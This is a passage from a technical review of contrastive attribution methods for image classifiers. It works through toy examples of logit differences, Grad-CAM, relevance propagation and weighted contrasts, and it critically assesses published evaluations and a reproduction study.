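The logit difference is the log of the ratio between the target's probability and the foil's. The vector v gives the target a weight of 1, the foil −1 and every other class 0. One backward pass computes the gradient of this difference, ∇y_a − ∇y_b.

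If an attribution method A is linear in the function it explains, then

A(y_a − y_b) = A(y_a) − A(y_b)

Gradient × input and integrated gradients are linear in this sense. So are Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all possible orders of adding the features. *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) lists linearity among the four properties that together uniquely determine Shapley values. For any of these methods, subtracting the foil's map from the target's gives the map for the logit difference.

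| Quantity of interest | Fur | Ears | Snout | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 3 |
| Dog logit | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Cat minus dog | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Cat minus bus | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |

Fur contributes nothing when cat is compared with dog, but it ranks first when cat is compared with bus, as it did for the cat logit alone. The attributions in each map still add up to the logit or logit difference being explained.

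The logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two class probabilities, so each attribution also corresponds to a factor that multiplies this ratio. On an all-zero input, the toy classifier finds cat and dog equally probable. Ears multiply the ratio of cat to dog by e², or about 7.4, snout multiplies it by e⁻¹, or about 0.37, and fur leaves it unchanged. The product is about 2.7, which matches the ratio of 0.705 to 0.259. Lipton leaves open how an explanation should handle several differences that work against each other, whereas the logit difference adds their positive and negative contributions.

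A term that all the logits share, such as the extra 4 × snout in the earlier example, cancels too. This is a mathematical counterpart to Lipton's reply to Temple. The probabilities determine the difference between two logits but neither logit alone, so "why cat rather than dog?" can have a definite answer even when the separate questions about each score don't.

Linearity makes the subtraction valid, but it doesn't make the maps informative. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) note that game theorists have called the additivity axiom behind Shapley values "mathematically convenient". Kumar and colleagues also consider a model that multiplies its features together. If the features are independent and average zero, each one gets an equal share of the output, whatever its own value. Subtracting two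 such maps would give the correct Shapley values for the difference, but the result would be just as uninformative.

### Reading the signs

A positive score means the feature favours the target over the foil, which can happen in several ways. Ears score 2 because they raise the cat logit by 1.5 and lower the dog logit by 0.5. A feature that lowered the cat logit by 1 and the dog logit by 3 would also score 2, even though it counts against both classes. A negative score means the feature favours the foil, and it is ambiguous in the same way.

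Zeros are easier to misread. Fur scores 0 for cat against dog because it contributes 2 to both logits, but a feature that affected no logit would also score 0. Comparing each class with a third can distinguish the two cases. Fur scores 3 for cat against bus and 3 for dog against bus, while a feature with no effect would score 0 in every comparison. The two single-class maps also help, but a shared shift can distort both.

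Deleting fur changes the logits for cat, dog and bus from (3, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1). Cat still leads dog by 1, as the zero implies, but is now tied with bus. Lipton describes a similar problem with a car that belches black smoke. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally leaves out the many causes that the smoke shares with normal running. The car still needs those causes, so an owner who removed one to stop the smoke might only stop the car.

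### What spoils the subtraction

The subtraction works on the raw maps of a linear method. Many programs process each map before displaying it, and subtracting the processed maps can give a different answer:

| Processing before subtraction | Cat map | Dog map | Cat minus dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1.5, −0.5) | (2, −0.5, 0.5) | (0, 2, −1) |
| Absolute values | (2, 1.5, 0.5) | (2, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
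| Negative values set to zero | (2, 1.5, 0) | (2, 0, 0.5) | (0, 1.5, −0.5) |
| Division by the map's total | (0.67, 0.5, −0.17) | (1, −0.25, 0.25) | (−0.33, 0.75, −0.42) |

Taking absolute values of the cat and dog maps before subtracting them makes the snout's scores cancel, because the snout counts against cat exactly as much as for dog. Setting negative values to zero, as Grad-CAM does in its last step, discards the evidence against each class, so ears lose the part of their score that came from lowering the dog logit. Dividing each map by its total is worse, because it makes fur look like evidence for dog.

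Grad-CAM can avoid this problem by computing its weights from the logit difference, adding up the weighted feature maps, and only then setting negative values to zero. The resulting map shows where the image favours the target over the foil, and swapping the two classes gives a map of where it favours the foil. If the three toy features were places in an image, the two maps would be (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

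Some rescaling errors are easy to miss. Stretching every map to run from 0 to 1 before subtracting preserves the direction of cat minus dog, because those two maps have the same lowest and highest values. For cat minus bus, it gives (1, −0.2, −1) instead of (3, 1, −1), so ears wrongly appear to favour the bus.

Layer-wise relevance propagation needs care at the top of the network. In the lower layers, it divides a unit's relevance into shares that depend only on the weights and activations, which are the same for every class. At the top, the denominator contains the logit. Under the plain rule the logit cancels, leaving (2, 1.5, −0.5) for cat. The variant that adds a small term ε to the denominator multiplies the map of a positive logit y by y/(y + ε), which differs between classes. With ε = 1, much larger than usual, the cat map shrinks to three quarters of its size and the dog map to two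 thirds. The cat map minus the dog map is then (0.17, 1.46, −0.71), so fur no longer cancels.

Rules that pass relevance only through positive contributions cause a similar problem. So does starting each pass from 1 instead of the logit, which under the plain rule amounts to dividing each map by its total. One solution is to merge the two outputs into a single unit whose weights are the target's minus the foil's, and apply the plain rule to it. The lower layers can then use other rules without affecting the cancellation.

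### Subtracting probabilities instead

Leino and colleagues use a different number for the same question. Their comparative quantity is the difference between two softmax outputs, D = p_a − p_b. Its gradient is

∇D = p_a(1 − D)∇y_a − p_b(1 + D)∇y_b − D Σ_{c≠a,b} p_c ∇y_c

The weights on the logits add up to zero, so a shift shared by all the logits cancels here too. But the last term brings in every class that the question didn't mention. When target and foil are tied, D is zero and that term vanishes, leaving p_a(∇y_a − ∇y_b), which gives the same map as the logit difference apart from scale. As the target's lead grows, the other classes can matter more.

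For cat against dog, gradient × input on D gives (0.05, 0.77, −0.39). Fur now has a small positive score because it lowers the probability of bus. That probability goes to cat and dog in proportion to their existing probabilities, so cat's lead over dog grows even though the ratio between them stays the same.

For cat against bus, the discrepancy is much larger. The map for D is (0.18, 0.41, −0.23), which ranks ears first, while the map for the logit difference is (3, 1, −1), which ranks fur first. Bus has a probability of only 0.035, so its logit gets a weight of −0.06 in the gradient of D, while the dog logit gets −0.17. Someone who asked "why cat rather than bus?" would get an answer mostly about dogs. The gradient of D also shrinks towards zero when the classifier is nearly certain of the target, as the gradient of a single probability does.

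Leino and colleagues applied their quantity to the classes "sports car" and "convertible" in VGG16. They measured the influence of the units in conv4_1, a middle convolutional layer, then visualised what the most influential ones responded to in each picture. When they explained only the probability of "sports car" for one photograph, the top two units picked out a wheel and the side of the car. When they explained the difference from "convertible", the top unit picked out the hard roof. The most influential feature map also highlighted the car's top in most of a set of other pictures that the network labelled "sports car".

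The result fits what people know about the two kinds of car. It is also what we would expect when shared evidence cancels, since both kinds have wheels. But the result rests on a few illustrative images, and Leino and colleagues don't report switching off the roof unit to see whether this shifted the network's output towards "convertible".

### Other outputs, other inputs and changed inputs

"Contrastive" also covers comparisons between inputs. Integrated gradients always compares the actual input with a baseline. In the toy example, the baseline has been an all-zero picture, but suppose it is instead a picture with fur and a snout but no ears, (1, 0, 1), which the classifier labels "dog".

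| Quantity of interest | All-zero baseline | Baseline with fur and snout |
|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | (2, 1.5, −0.5) | (0, 1.5, 0) |
| Cat minus dog | (0, 2, −1) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Cat minus bus | (3, 1, −1) | (0, 1, 0) |

Fur scores 0 in every row with the new baseline because both pictures have it. With the all-zero baseline, fur scores 0 only against dog, because it supports both classes. So the choice of baseline and the choice of foil can each remove the same feature from a heatmap, for unrelated reasons.

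Shapley values have a comparison of this kind built in. Kumar and colleagues read the usual version as an answer to "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the model's average output. They object that the data may contain no input that produces the average output, so someone who understands the situation need not have expected it. They also discuss an alternative from Merrick and Taly, which compares f(x) with the output f(r) for reference inputs r. This comparison is more concrete, but someone has to choose the references.

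Watson wants the person asking to guide the choice of references. Someone with an average credit score may want to know why it isn't better than average, and a comparison with the average can't answer that. Watson's method draws the references from cases with the outcome the person has in mind, and can limit them to people of, say, a similar age and income. The foil then helps select the comparison inputs, while the explained function can still be a single score.

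Miller distinguishes the two comparisons by whether the alternative happened. A "counterfactual question" asks why P occurred rather than a hypothetical Q in the same situation. A "bi-factual question" asks why P occurred in one situation but Q occurred in another. For example, clinicians using a diagnostic system wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis. In 2021 Miller knew of no work in explainable AI that addressed bi-factual questions, although an attribution with a real patient as its baseline comes close.

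His bi-factual questions also include why an updated model treats the same input differently from the old one. A linear method can answer this by explaining the difference between the two models' outputs. Taking the target-minus-foil difference within each model first would be safer, because each model may shift all its class scores by a different amount.

Machine-learning researchers instead use "counterfactual explanation" to mean a nearby input that would receive a different output. Watson defines it as the input x̃ closest to x among those with the alternative outcome. In the toy classifier, the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by 2 × ears − snout. The shortest move that makes them equal lowers ears from 1 to 0.6 and raises snout from 1 to 1.2. These changes are proportional to (0, 2, −1), the gradient of the logit difference, so here the gradient lies along the shortest route. In a deep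 network, the gradient describes the logit difference only close to the input, and the nearest picture that the network would classify as a dog may lie in another direction.

Attributions are an unreliable guide to such changes even in simple models. Kumar and colleagues give the example of f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x varies around zero and the average output is 0. For a person with x = 1, the output is 2 and x, the only feature, has a Shapley value of +2. This output is the maximum, so any change to x would lower it, but the positive Shapley value might lead the person to conclude that raising x further would help.

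Miller complains that most methods for answering "why not?" questions find a changed input without stating the difference between fact and foil. He defines a contrastive cause as a pair made up of the actual values and the values the foil would have needed. For "bee" rather than "fly", the pairs are a stinger against no stinger and four wings against two. Both insects have the same number of legs and eyes, so those features don't appear. A map of the logit difference supplies only part of this, because it shows that ears favour cat over dog but not what a dog's ears would look like.

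### Choosing the foil

Asking "why cat rather than dog?" presupposes that the classifier scored "cat" higher than "dog". If someone asks why the toy classifier chose "dog" rather than "cat", the right response is to correct them, but the software will still return a map, (0, −2, 1). The only sign of the mistake is that the map's total, −1, is negative. The logit difference works for any two classes, whether or not either was the final prediction, so one can still ask why "dog" outranked "bus".

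A classifier trained on cats, dogs and buses has no logit for "fox", so "fox" is an infeasible foil. Miller holds that the answer to a question about an infeasible foil should say that the foil is infeasible. A foil can also be compatible with the target. A network that scores each label separately with a sigmoid can report both a cat and a dog in one photograph, and "why cat rather than dog?" then rests on the false assumption that the network did not report a dog. For such a network, y_a − y_b is the log of the ratio of the two labels' odds, not of their probabilities.

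According to Miller, people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, and the foil is what they had expected. They often leave the foil unstated, so the same wording can express different questions, as Hilton (1991) points out. Someone who asks why the United States dropped an atom bomb on Japan in 1945 may be comparing this with North Korea in 1951, where it didn't drop one. The answer might then be that in 1945 the United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear. In an example from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why he drank something, but not why he chose water over tea.

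The foil depends on the person asking, so a program can't determine it from the model alone. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest asking the user for it, or producing a separate explanation for each possible foil and ranking them if there are too many to show. When they examined mistakes by a news classifier, they used the correct label as the foil. One article about a software flaw in Siemens phones belonged under business, but the classifier put it under science and technology. They deleted parts of the text instead of computing gradients, and found that the classifier chose "business" when given only the body of the article. Adding back "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the title was enough to change the label back to science and technology.

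When the model is right, or nobody knows the correct label, the runner-up is a sensible default because its score is closest to the predicted class's. The user may still have expected a different class, so an interface that chooses the runner-up automatically should name it.

The most useful foils usually resemble the target. Lipton explains that a specific foil holds fixed everything the two cases have in common, even similarities the questioner doesn't know about. A similar class, such as dog for cat, therefore cancels more of the target's evidence than a remote one such as bus, which cancels little and can add to the evidence it should remove. Fur, for example, scores 2 for the cat logit but 3 for cat against bus, because it also counts against bus. A heatmap for cat against bus may then show little more than what makes the picture look like an animal.

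With a linear method, users don't have to choose a foil in advance. They can keep one unprocessed map per class and switch foils by subtracting a different map. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, 1,000 maps are enough to compute the contrast for any of the 499,500 possible pairs.

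## How have contrastive attributions been built and tested on image classifiers?

Switching to another class or foil is useful only if the heatmap changes, and on image classifiers it often barely does. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, gave VGG16 photographs containing both zebras and elephants. For each photograph, they used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to make one map for "zebra" and one for "African elephant". The two maps were almost the same, and each highlighted both animals. For other photographs, the maps for the top three classes were also nearly identical on AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, and so was a map for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred.

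Researchers have since built several methods that remove what the classes share. Testing these methods is harder than building them, because nobody knows the correct heatmap for an ordinary trained network.

### Contrastive relevance propagation

Gu and colleagues blame the route relevance takes back through the network. A ReLU unit that output zero receives no relevance. A max-pooling unit, which keeps only the largest value in a small region, sends all its relevance back to where that value came from. Both effects depend on the photograph, not the class, so relevance reaches the same pixels whichever class is being explained. This can't be the whole explanation, since two maps can cover the same pixels with very different scores. Their LRP rule probably matters too, because above the first layer it passes relevance only through positive contributions and so never subtracts evidence against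 a class.

Their remedy, contrastive LRP (CLRP), makes a second map for the opposite of the target, such as "non-zebra". It subtracts this map from the target's and sets negative values to zero. Both maps start from the same score, so they have the same total and need no rescaling. There are two versions:

- CLRP1 starts the second map from all the other classes, dividing the target's score equally among them.
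- CLRP2 starts the second map from the target again, but reverses the signs of its last-layer weights, so relevance goes to the units that count against the target.

In the toy classifier, the positive-only rule divides the cat logit of 3 between fur and ears, giving (1.71, 1.29, 0) for fur, ears and snout. CLRP1 then assigns 1.5 each to dog and bus. The rule divides dog's share between fur and snout and bus's share between ears and snout, so the second map is (1.2, 0.75, 1.05). Subtracting this from the first map and setting the negative value to zero leaves (0.51, 0.54, 0). Fur now scores just below ears, and the gap is small because the equal split gives bus as much weight as dog.

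CLRP2 gives a different result. After the sign reversal, snout is the only feature with a positive weight, so it receives the whole 3 in the second map. The final map is (1.71, 1.29, 0), and fur still ranks first. CLRP2 doesn't use the dog weights, so its map doesn't reflect that fur supports "dog" just as much. In a deep network, CLRP2 can separate a zebra from an elephant only if the units that respond to elephants have negative weights for "zebra".

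Both versions separated the two animals on VGG16, even in pictures of mixed herds. But Gu and colleagues acknowledge that similar classes still get similar maps, and they leave finer distinctions to future work.

They also ran two tests on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. One was a pointing game, which originally counted a hit when a map's highest point fell inside the box annotators had drawn around the object. Pointing at the centre of the picture does surprisingly well at this, so they made the test harder. They kept only the strongest pixels, up to a set share of the map's total, and counted a hit only if all of them fell inside the box. Both CLRP versions consistently beat LRP, and they also beat the plain gradient. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back, did better than CLRP on VGG16 when only the strongest pixels remained,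 but worse otherwise.

In the other test, they covered a 9 × 9 patch around each map's highest point with average pixel values and measured how far the correct class's activation fell:

| Network | Random patch | Gradient | Guided backpropagation | LRP | CLRP1 | CLRP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.077 | 0.172 | 0.184 | 0.162 | 0.209 | 0.203 |
| VGG16 | 0.081 | 0.376 | 0.448 | 0.371 | 0.384 | 0.391 |

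CLRP improves on LRP in both rows, though only slightly on VGG16. Guided backpropagation does best on VGG16, even though Gu and colleagues cite it as a method whose maps hardly depend on the class. This suggests the test doesn't measure what they intended, because covering a feature that supports every class lowers the correct class's activation as much as covering one that supports only that class. The pointing game has a similar weakness, because a method that outlined the main object regardless of class would score well on pictures of a single object.

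A smaller experiment comes closer to testing specificity. For a picture that VGG16 labelled "toyshop", Gu and colleagues used CLRP2 maps to find the most important patch for each of eight internal units. They covered each patch in turn and recorded the activations of all eight units. The unit whose patch was covered often showed the largest drop. Maps that only marked the most prominent object would not produce this pattern. The same design would work for output classes.

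### Backpropagating a loss towards the foil

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) describes a method, known as Contrast-CAM, that lets the user choose the foil, b. The method computes the training loss as if b were the correct label, then applies Grad-CAM to that loss instead of a class score.

With cross-entropy, the loss is L = −log p_b. Since log p_b = y_b − log Σₛ exp(yₛ), its gradient is

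∇L = Σₛ pₛ∇yₛ − ∇y_b

The probabilities add up to 1, so we can also write this as

∇L = Σ_{s≠b} pₛ(∇yₛ − ∇y_b)

Contrast-CAM averages the gradients of the logit differences between every other class and the foil b, weighting each class by its probability. When the probability p_a of the target a is close to 1, this average approaches ∇y_a − ∇y_b. Otherwise the map is an answer to the broader question "why not b?", and the target is weighted by its probability like any other class.

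With "dog" as the foil, the toy classifier's scores are (−0.11, 1.45, −0.71), compared with (0, 2, −1) for the logit difference. Fur's score becomes slightly negative because fur favours dog over bus. With "bus" as the foil, the scores are (2.89, 0.45, −0.71), compared with (3, 1, −1). Ears lose more than half their score because they favour bus over dog.

The paper's examples fit what people know about the objects. Grad-CAM for "spoonbill" highlights the bird's body, while the contrast with "flamingo" highlights its neck, which is shorter and less curved than a flamingo's. For a bull mastiff, the contrast with "boxer" highlights the snout. A contrast between a convertible and a coupé highlights the roof.

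Prabhushankar and colleagues also computed all 999 contrasts for the bull mastiff photograph and found that most looked alike. The maps for "why not a golf ball?" and "why not a minibus?" mostly highlight the dog's face. This is probably because the sum Σₛ pₛ∇yₛ in the formula is the same for every foil, and if the photograph contains little that affects the golf ball or minibus logit, subtracting that logit's gradient hardly changes the map.

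When the foil is the predicted class itself, the map shows which parts of the image reduce the classifier's confidence. In a photograph of a bull mastiff beside a cat, it highlights the cat.

They also tried the method on a network that rates image quality from 0 to 1, using squared error as the loss. For a score P and an alternative score Q, the gradient is 2(P − Q)∇P. Changing Q therefore changes only the gradient's size and sign, not the relative importance of the features. Yet their maps for "why 0.58 rather than 0.75?" and "why 0.58 rather than 1?" highlight different areas, probably because the network rates an image patch by patch. A patch rated 0.9 is above 0.75 but below 1, so the sign of its gradient differs between the two questions.

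All this evidence consists of pictures. Prabhushankar and colleagues don't report covering the spoonbill's neck to see whether the network's score for "flamingo" rises relative to its score for "spoonbill". Doing so would test the explanation against the network's behavior instead of against our knowledge of birds.

### Mean, max and weighted contrasts

Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), compare three ways to subtract the other classes' maps when the user hasn't named a foil. The mean contrast subtracts their average. The max contrast subtracts only the map of the highest-scoring other class. The weighted contrast, which Wang and Wang propose, weights the other classes' maps by probability. As shown earlier, this is equivalent to explaining the target's probability at a single input.

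| Contrast | Map for cat (fur, ears, snout) | Map for dog (fur, ears, snout) |
|---|---|---|
| None (logit) | (2, 1.5, −0.5) | (2, −0.5, 0.5) |
| Mean | (1.5, 1.5, −1) | (1.5, −1.5, 0.5) |
| Max | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) |
| Weighted | (0.36, 1.88, −1.00) | (0.14, −1.95, 0.95) |

The mean contrast is the map for the mean-centred logit multiplied by C/(C − 1). It leaves fur tied for first place because it gives bus the same weight as dog. The max contrast is the logit difference with the highest-scoring other class as foil. The maps for the top two classes are therefore exact opposites, and neither uses the third class.

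Wang and Wang illustrate the same behaviour on photographs of birds from 200 species. The mean contrast looked almost identical to ordinary Grad-CAM, because the other 199 maps partly cancelled out and each had a weight of only 1/199. In one picture, the bird's head supported both the top class, "groove-billed ani", and the third class, "shiny cowbird". The weighted contrast showed that the head supported the cowbird more, whereas the max contrast did not include the cowbird.

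Their first numerical test altered all 50,000 ImageNet validation images very slightly, moving each pixel up or down according to the sign of its attribution, in one, two or ten steps. They repeated this for nine convolutional networks. Changes based on the weighted contrast raised the target's probability and the accuracy more than changes based on any other map. Changes in the logit didn't match changes in the probability or the accuracy.

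The outcome supports their claim that the logit and the probability are different targets, but it was almost mathematically guaranteed. If each pixel can change by only a tiny amount, moving every pixel in the direction of its derivative raises a number fastest. The weighted contrast has the same signs as the gradient of the probability, so a small enough step along it must raise the probability at least as much as any other step of that size. The same is true of the logit and its own gradient. Neither result shows which map explains the classifier better.

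The second test made much larger changes. Wang and Wang fine-tuned VGG-16 on five datasets of closely related classes: birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars. They computed Grad-CAM without discarding negative values, then kept only the regions with positive scores, or only those with negative scores, and blurred the rest. They also tried replacing the removed regions with zeros or the average colour. Their second attribution method was linear approximation, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient without averaging the gradients first.

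They scored the outcome by relative probability, the top class's or runner-up's share of the probability that the two hold together:

exp(y₁) / (exp(y₁) + exp(y₂))

The test used only images whose runner-up class had a probability above 0.1. For one photograph, the classifier gave "northern fulmar" a probability of 0.731 and "black-footed albatross" 0.221. Blurring the regions that ordinary Grad-CAM scored as negative for the albatross should have raised the albatross's probability, but it fell to 0.013. When the weighted contrast was used to choose the negative regions instead, blurring them raised the probability to 0.835.

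The averages for the five datasets showed the same effect. Blurring everything except the runner-up class's positive regions raised that class's relative probability from about 0.3 to between 0.41 and 0.67 with regions from ordinary Grad-CAM, and to between 0.78 and 0.89 with regions from the weighted contrast.

### What the reproduction confirmed

Three years later, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the main experiments with their own code. For the blurring test they used the bird dataset, CUB-200. They also blurred equal numbers of pixels for the two maps, so that neither could benefit from having larger positive or negative areas. The results for Grad-CAM and Gaussian blur were close to the originals:

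| Regions kept | Original study: before | Logit map | Weighted map | Reproduction: before | Logit map | Weighted map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top class, positive | 0.710 | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Top class, negative | 0.710 | 0.440 | 0.248 | 0.712 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Runner-up, positive | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Runner-up, negative | 0.290 | 0.418 | 0.137 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

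In the reproduction, keeping only the runner-up's positive regions raised its relative probability from 0.288 to 0.461 with the logit map and to 0.759 with the weighted map. The logit map's result is even weaker than it looks, because keeping the regions it scored as negative also raised the runner-up's relative probability, to 0.402. In the original study, keeping the negative regions raised it slightly more than keeping the positive ones. Blurring probably moves the two classes towards equal probability whichever regions it removes. The weighted map, by contrast, moved the relative probability in the predicted direction in all four rows.

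However, the four rows are not independent tests of the weighted map. The top two classes hold most of the probability in these images, so their weighted maps are nearly opposites, and keeping the top class's negative regions is almost the same as keeping the second class's positive ones.

Eriksson and colleagues also got similar results on the tiny-perturbation test after correcting the published method. The paper gave a limit of 0.001 per pixel, but its authors told Eriksson's group that they had used 0.003. The paper's formula for enforcing the limit also swapped the minimum and maximum, so it would have had no effect on normal pixel values. In the reproduction, the weighted and max contrasts raised the probability and accuracy, while the ordinary gradient and the mean contrast raised the logit.

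Eriksson and colleagues' heatmaps had much larger negative areas than Wang and Wang's. Ordinary Grad-CAM also gave more negative than positive area in every picture they displayed, contrary to a claim in the original paper's appendix. They suspect the two teams drew the maps differently, but they couldn't check because the original paper didn't describe its drawing procedure.

They also tried other methods and networks. XGrad-CAM, which weights the feature maps differently, gave results much like Grad-CAM's. After they removed the absolute values from FullGrad, its maps were entirely negative, so they had to rescale them to get any contrast. On vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let every patch influence every other, most Grad-CAM maps made no sense with or without the contrast. A method that traces attention back to the patches worked better.

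Eriksson and colleagues object that the original paper judged every map by class probabilities, so maps computed from a probability were bound to do better. This objection is decisive for the tiny perturbations, where the algebra guarantees the result. It is weaker for the blurring test, where the changes are far too large for a gradient to guarantee anything, but the weighted map still correctly predicted which regions would favour which class.

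But the blurring test still measures only how well a map separates two classes, which the logit map isn't designed to do. The test also depends only on y₁ − y₂, so the natural comparison is with a map of that logit difference, which is the max contrast for the top class. The published tables compare the weighted map only with the logit map, so they support using a contrast but don't show that the weighted contrast is better than subtracting the runner-up's logit.

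The choice of images matters too. When Eriksson and colleagues kept only images whose runner-up had a probability below 0.1, the top class initially averaged a score of 0.985. Keeping only the positive regions left the score at 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the weighted map. They suggest that with no single strong rival, the other classes' maps largely cancel when averaged. The score also had almost no room to rise, so this comparison couldn't have revealed much of an advantage. With the negative regions, the score had room to fall, and the weighted map still did better, lowering it to 0.351, compared with 0.442 for the logit map.

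### Removing a shared direction

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, change Grad-CAM in a different way. They first run the classifier on a validation set and record which classes it confuses. For each target, they take the three classes most often confused with it and average the gradients of their logits with respect to a late layer's activations. Call this average ḡ and the target's own gradient g. CASE removes from g the part that points along ḡ:

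g⊥ = g − βḡ, where β = (g · ḡ) / ‖ḡ‖²

It multiplies the result by the activations, adds up the channels and sets negative values to zero.

This differs from subtracting the foil because β depends on the angle between the gradients and on their lengths. For cat, with dog as the only confused class, β is 3/4.5, or 0.67. The map before the last step is (0.67, 1.83, −0.83), so fur still counts in favour of "cat" even though it supports both classes equally. The map explains y_cat − 0.67 y_dog at this input. The weights 1 and −0.67 don't add up to zero, so adding 4 × snout to every logit changes the map to (0.45, 1.89, 0.01).

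Williamson and colleagues tested whether maps change with the class by comparing the top 5% of pixels for the predicted class and the runner-up. A method passed on a network if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. On ImageNet, CASE passed on all four networks (ResNet-50, VGG-19, DenseNet-201 and ConvNeXt-Large), while Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet-201. Of four other methods related to Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Grad-CAM++ passed on three networks, LayerCAM on two and Ablation-CAM on one.

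DenseNet's results depended on the layer. Only CASE and Score-CAM still passed when the maps were made at the normalisation layer just before the classifier instead of at the last convolution. The paper attributes the methods' success at the last convolution to sparse, class-specific activity there, with fewer than 20 channels typically active. But that convolution supplies only 32 of the 1,920 channels the classifier uses, so a map made there leaves out most of the evidence. This omission may be why the maps differed between classes.

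A low overlap is necessary for a map to distinguish two classes, but it isn't sufficient. Two random maps would share only about 5% of their top pixels and would pass easily. Williamson and colleagues therefore also covered the top 5% of pixels and measured the fall in the predicted class's probability:

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.192 | 0.113 | 0.136 | 0.133 |
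| CASE | 0.205 | 0.116 | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| LayerCAM | 0.169 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.154 |
| Score-CAM | 0.206 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.147 |

CASE didn't differ significantly from Grad-CAM on any network. LayerCAM and Score-CAM did significantly better than CASE on VGG. The paper's text says that Grad-CAM++ did too, but its table shows Grad-CAM++ doing worse, with a fall of 0.102 against 0.132 for CASE.

Together, the tests show that CASE's maps differ between classes and cover pixels that matter to the prediction. They don't show that the differences correspond to the right classes, because neither test measures how removing those pixels affects the runner-up class. Williamson and colleagues also didn't compare CASE with other contrastive methods, a limitation they acknowledge.

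### Matching the test to the question

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that a heatmap should be tested against the question it is meant to answer. They classify questions by reference frame and granularity. The reference frame is what the class is compared with, such as the shih-tzu in "why husky and not shih-tzu?", and a question like "why husky?" states no alternative. Granularity is how broad the category is, so "why dog?" is coarser than "why husky?". A question can combine the two, as in "why husky and not other dogs?" They formed the broader categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning.

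They propose a measure for each of four kinds of question. Each one blacks out the highest-scoring 10% to 90% of pixels in steps and averages the effect on the softmax probabilities:

- For one class against another, it measures how far one class leads after the removal of the pixels that favour the other.
- For a class against the rest of its group, it combines the fall in that class's probability with the average rise in the others'.
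- For a group alone, it measures the average fall across the group's classes.
- For one group against another, it combines the average fall in the first with the average rise in the second.

The first measure depends on both classes, unlike the test used for CASE. It therefore avoids the problem with Gu and colleagues' patch test, because covering evidence that helps both classes equally need not change which one scores higher.

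Elisha and colleagues used the measures to compare five methods on convolutional networks and five on transformers, across four networks and three datasets in total. Iterated Integrated Attributions, which extends integrated gradients across several layers, came first on all four measures. Three of the four authors had helped develop that method. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it scored 25.1 for one class against another, compared with 22.6 for Grad-CAM and 13.5 for integrated gradients.

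It came only third on CDROP, an older measure of contrast, which Elisha and colleagues take as evidence against CDROP. They may be right, but without a known correct heatmap, a disagreement between two measures could mean that either one is faulty.

They also conclude that groups are easier to explain than single classes, because the group measures gave higher scores. But the scores aren't on a common scale, since one measure subtracts two probabilities, while others average over many classes or halve the result.

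The experiment compares attribution methods more than ways of forming a contrast. For the contrastive questions, the team used Wang and Wang's version of Grad-CAM and adapted the other methods to match it. The experiment doesn't show which of the weighted contrast, the logit difference and CASE gives the best answer for a given method.

### From pixels to concepts

Even a correct contrastive heatmap shows only where the evidence is. If it highlights a beagle's head, readers still have to guess whether the colour, the ears or the shape made the difference. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) explains the logit difference in terms of visual patterns instead of pixels.

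They take a ResNet50's activations just before its final layer for many image crops of one class. They use non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate each set of activations as a sum of ten recurring patterns, or concepts, in varying amounts. They then rebuild the activations from these amounts and apply integrated gradients to the logit difference, with the amounts as the features and zero as the baseline. If only a linear layer follows, as in the toy classifier, a concept's score is its amount multiplied by the difference between its effects on the two logits.

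This changed the ranking of concepts for beagles against English foxhounds, which the network often confuses. One concept that mattered a great deal for "beagle" overall mattered much less in the comparison. Another, also extracted from beagle pictures, strongly favoured "foxhound".

Visser and colleagues also split each score into the concept's effect on the target's logit and its effect on the foil's. The split distinguishes three cases:

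- A shared effect raises or lowers both logits, so it partly or wholly cancels.
- A one-sided effect changes mainly one logit.
- An opposed effect raises one logit and lowers the other.

If the toy features were concepts, fur would have a shared effect on the cat and dog scores, while ears would have opposed effects. Separating shared from opposed effects would also show that fur's contrastive score is zero because its effects on the two classes cancel. In the beagle example, several concepts had large effects that were shared with the foxhound and so cancelled. More concepts clearly favoured the beagle when it was compared with the Rhodesian ridgeback, a less similar dog.

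Unlike the logit difference, the split into opposed and shared features can change when the same term is added to every logit. In the toy classifier, adding 4 × snout to every logit changes snout's effects on cat and dog from −0.5 and 0.5 to 3.5 and 4.5. This moves snout from opposed to shared, though its score in the comparison remains −1. Computing the two effects from mean-centred logits would remove this ambiguity.

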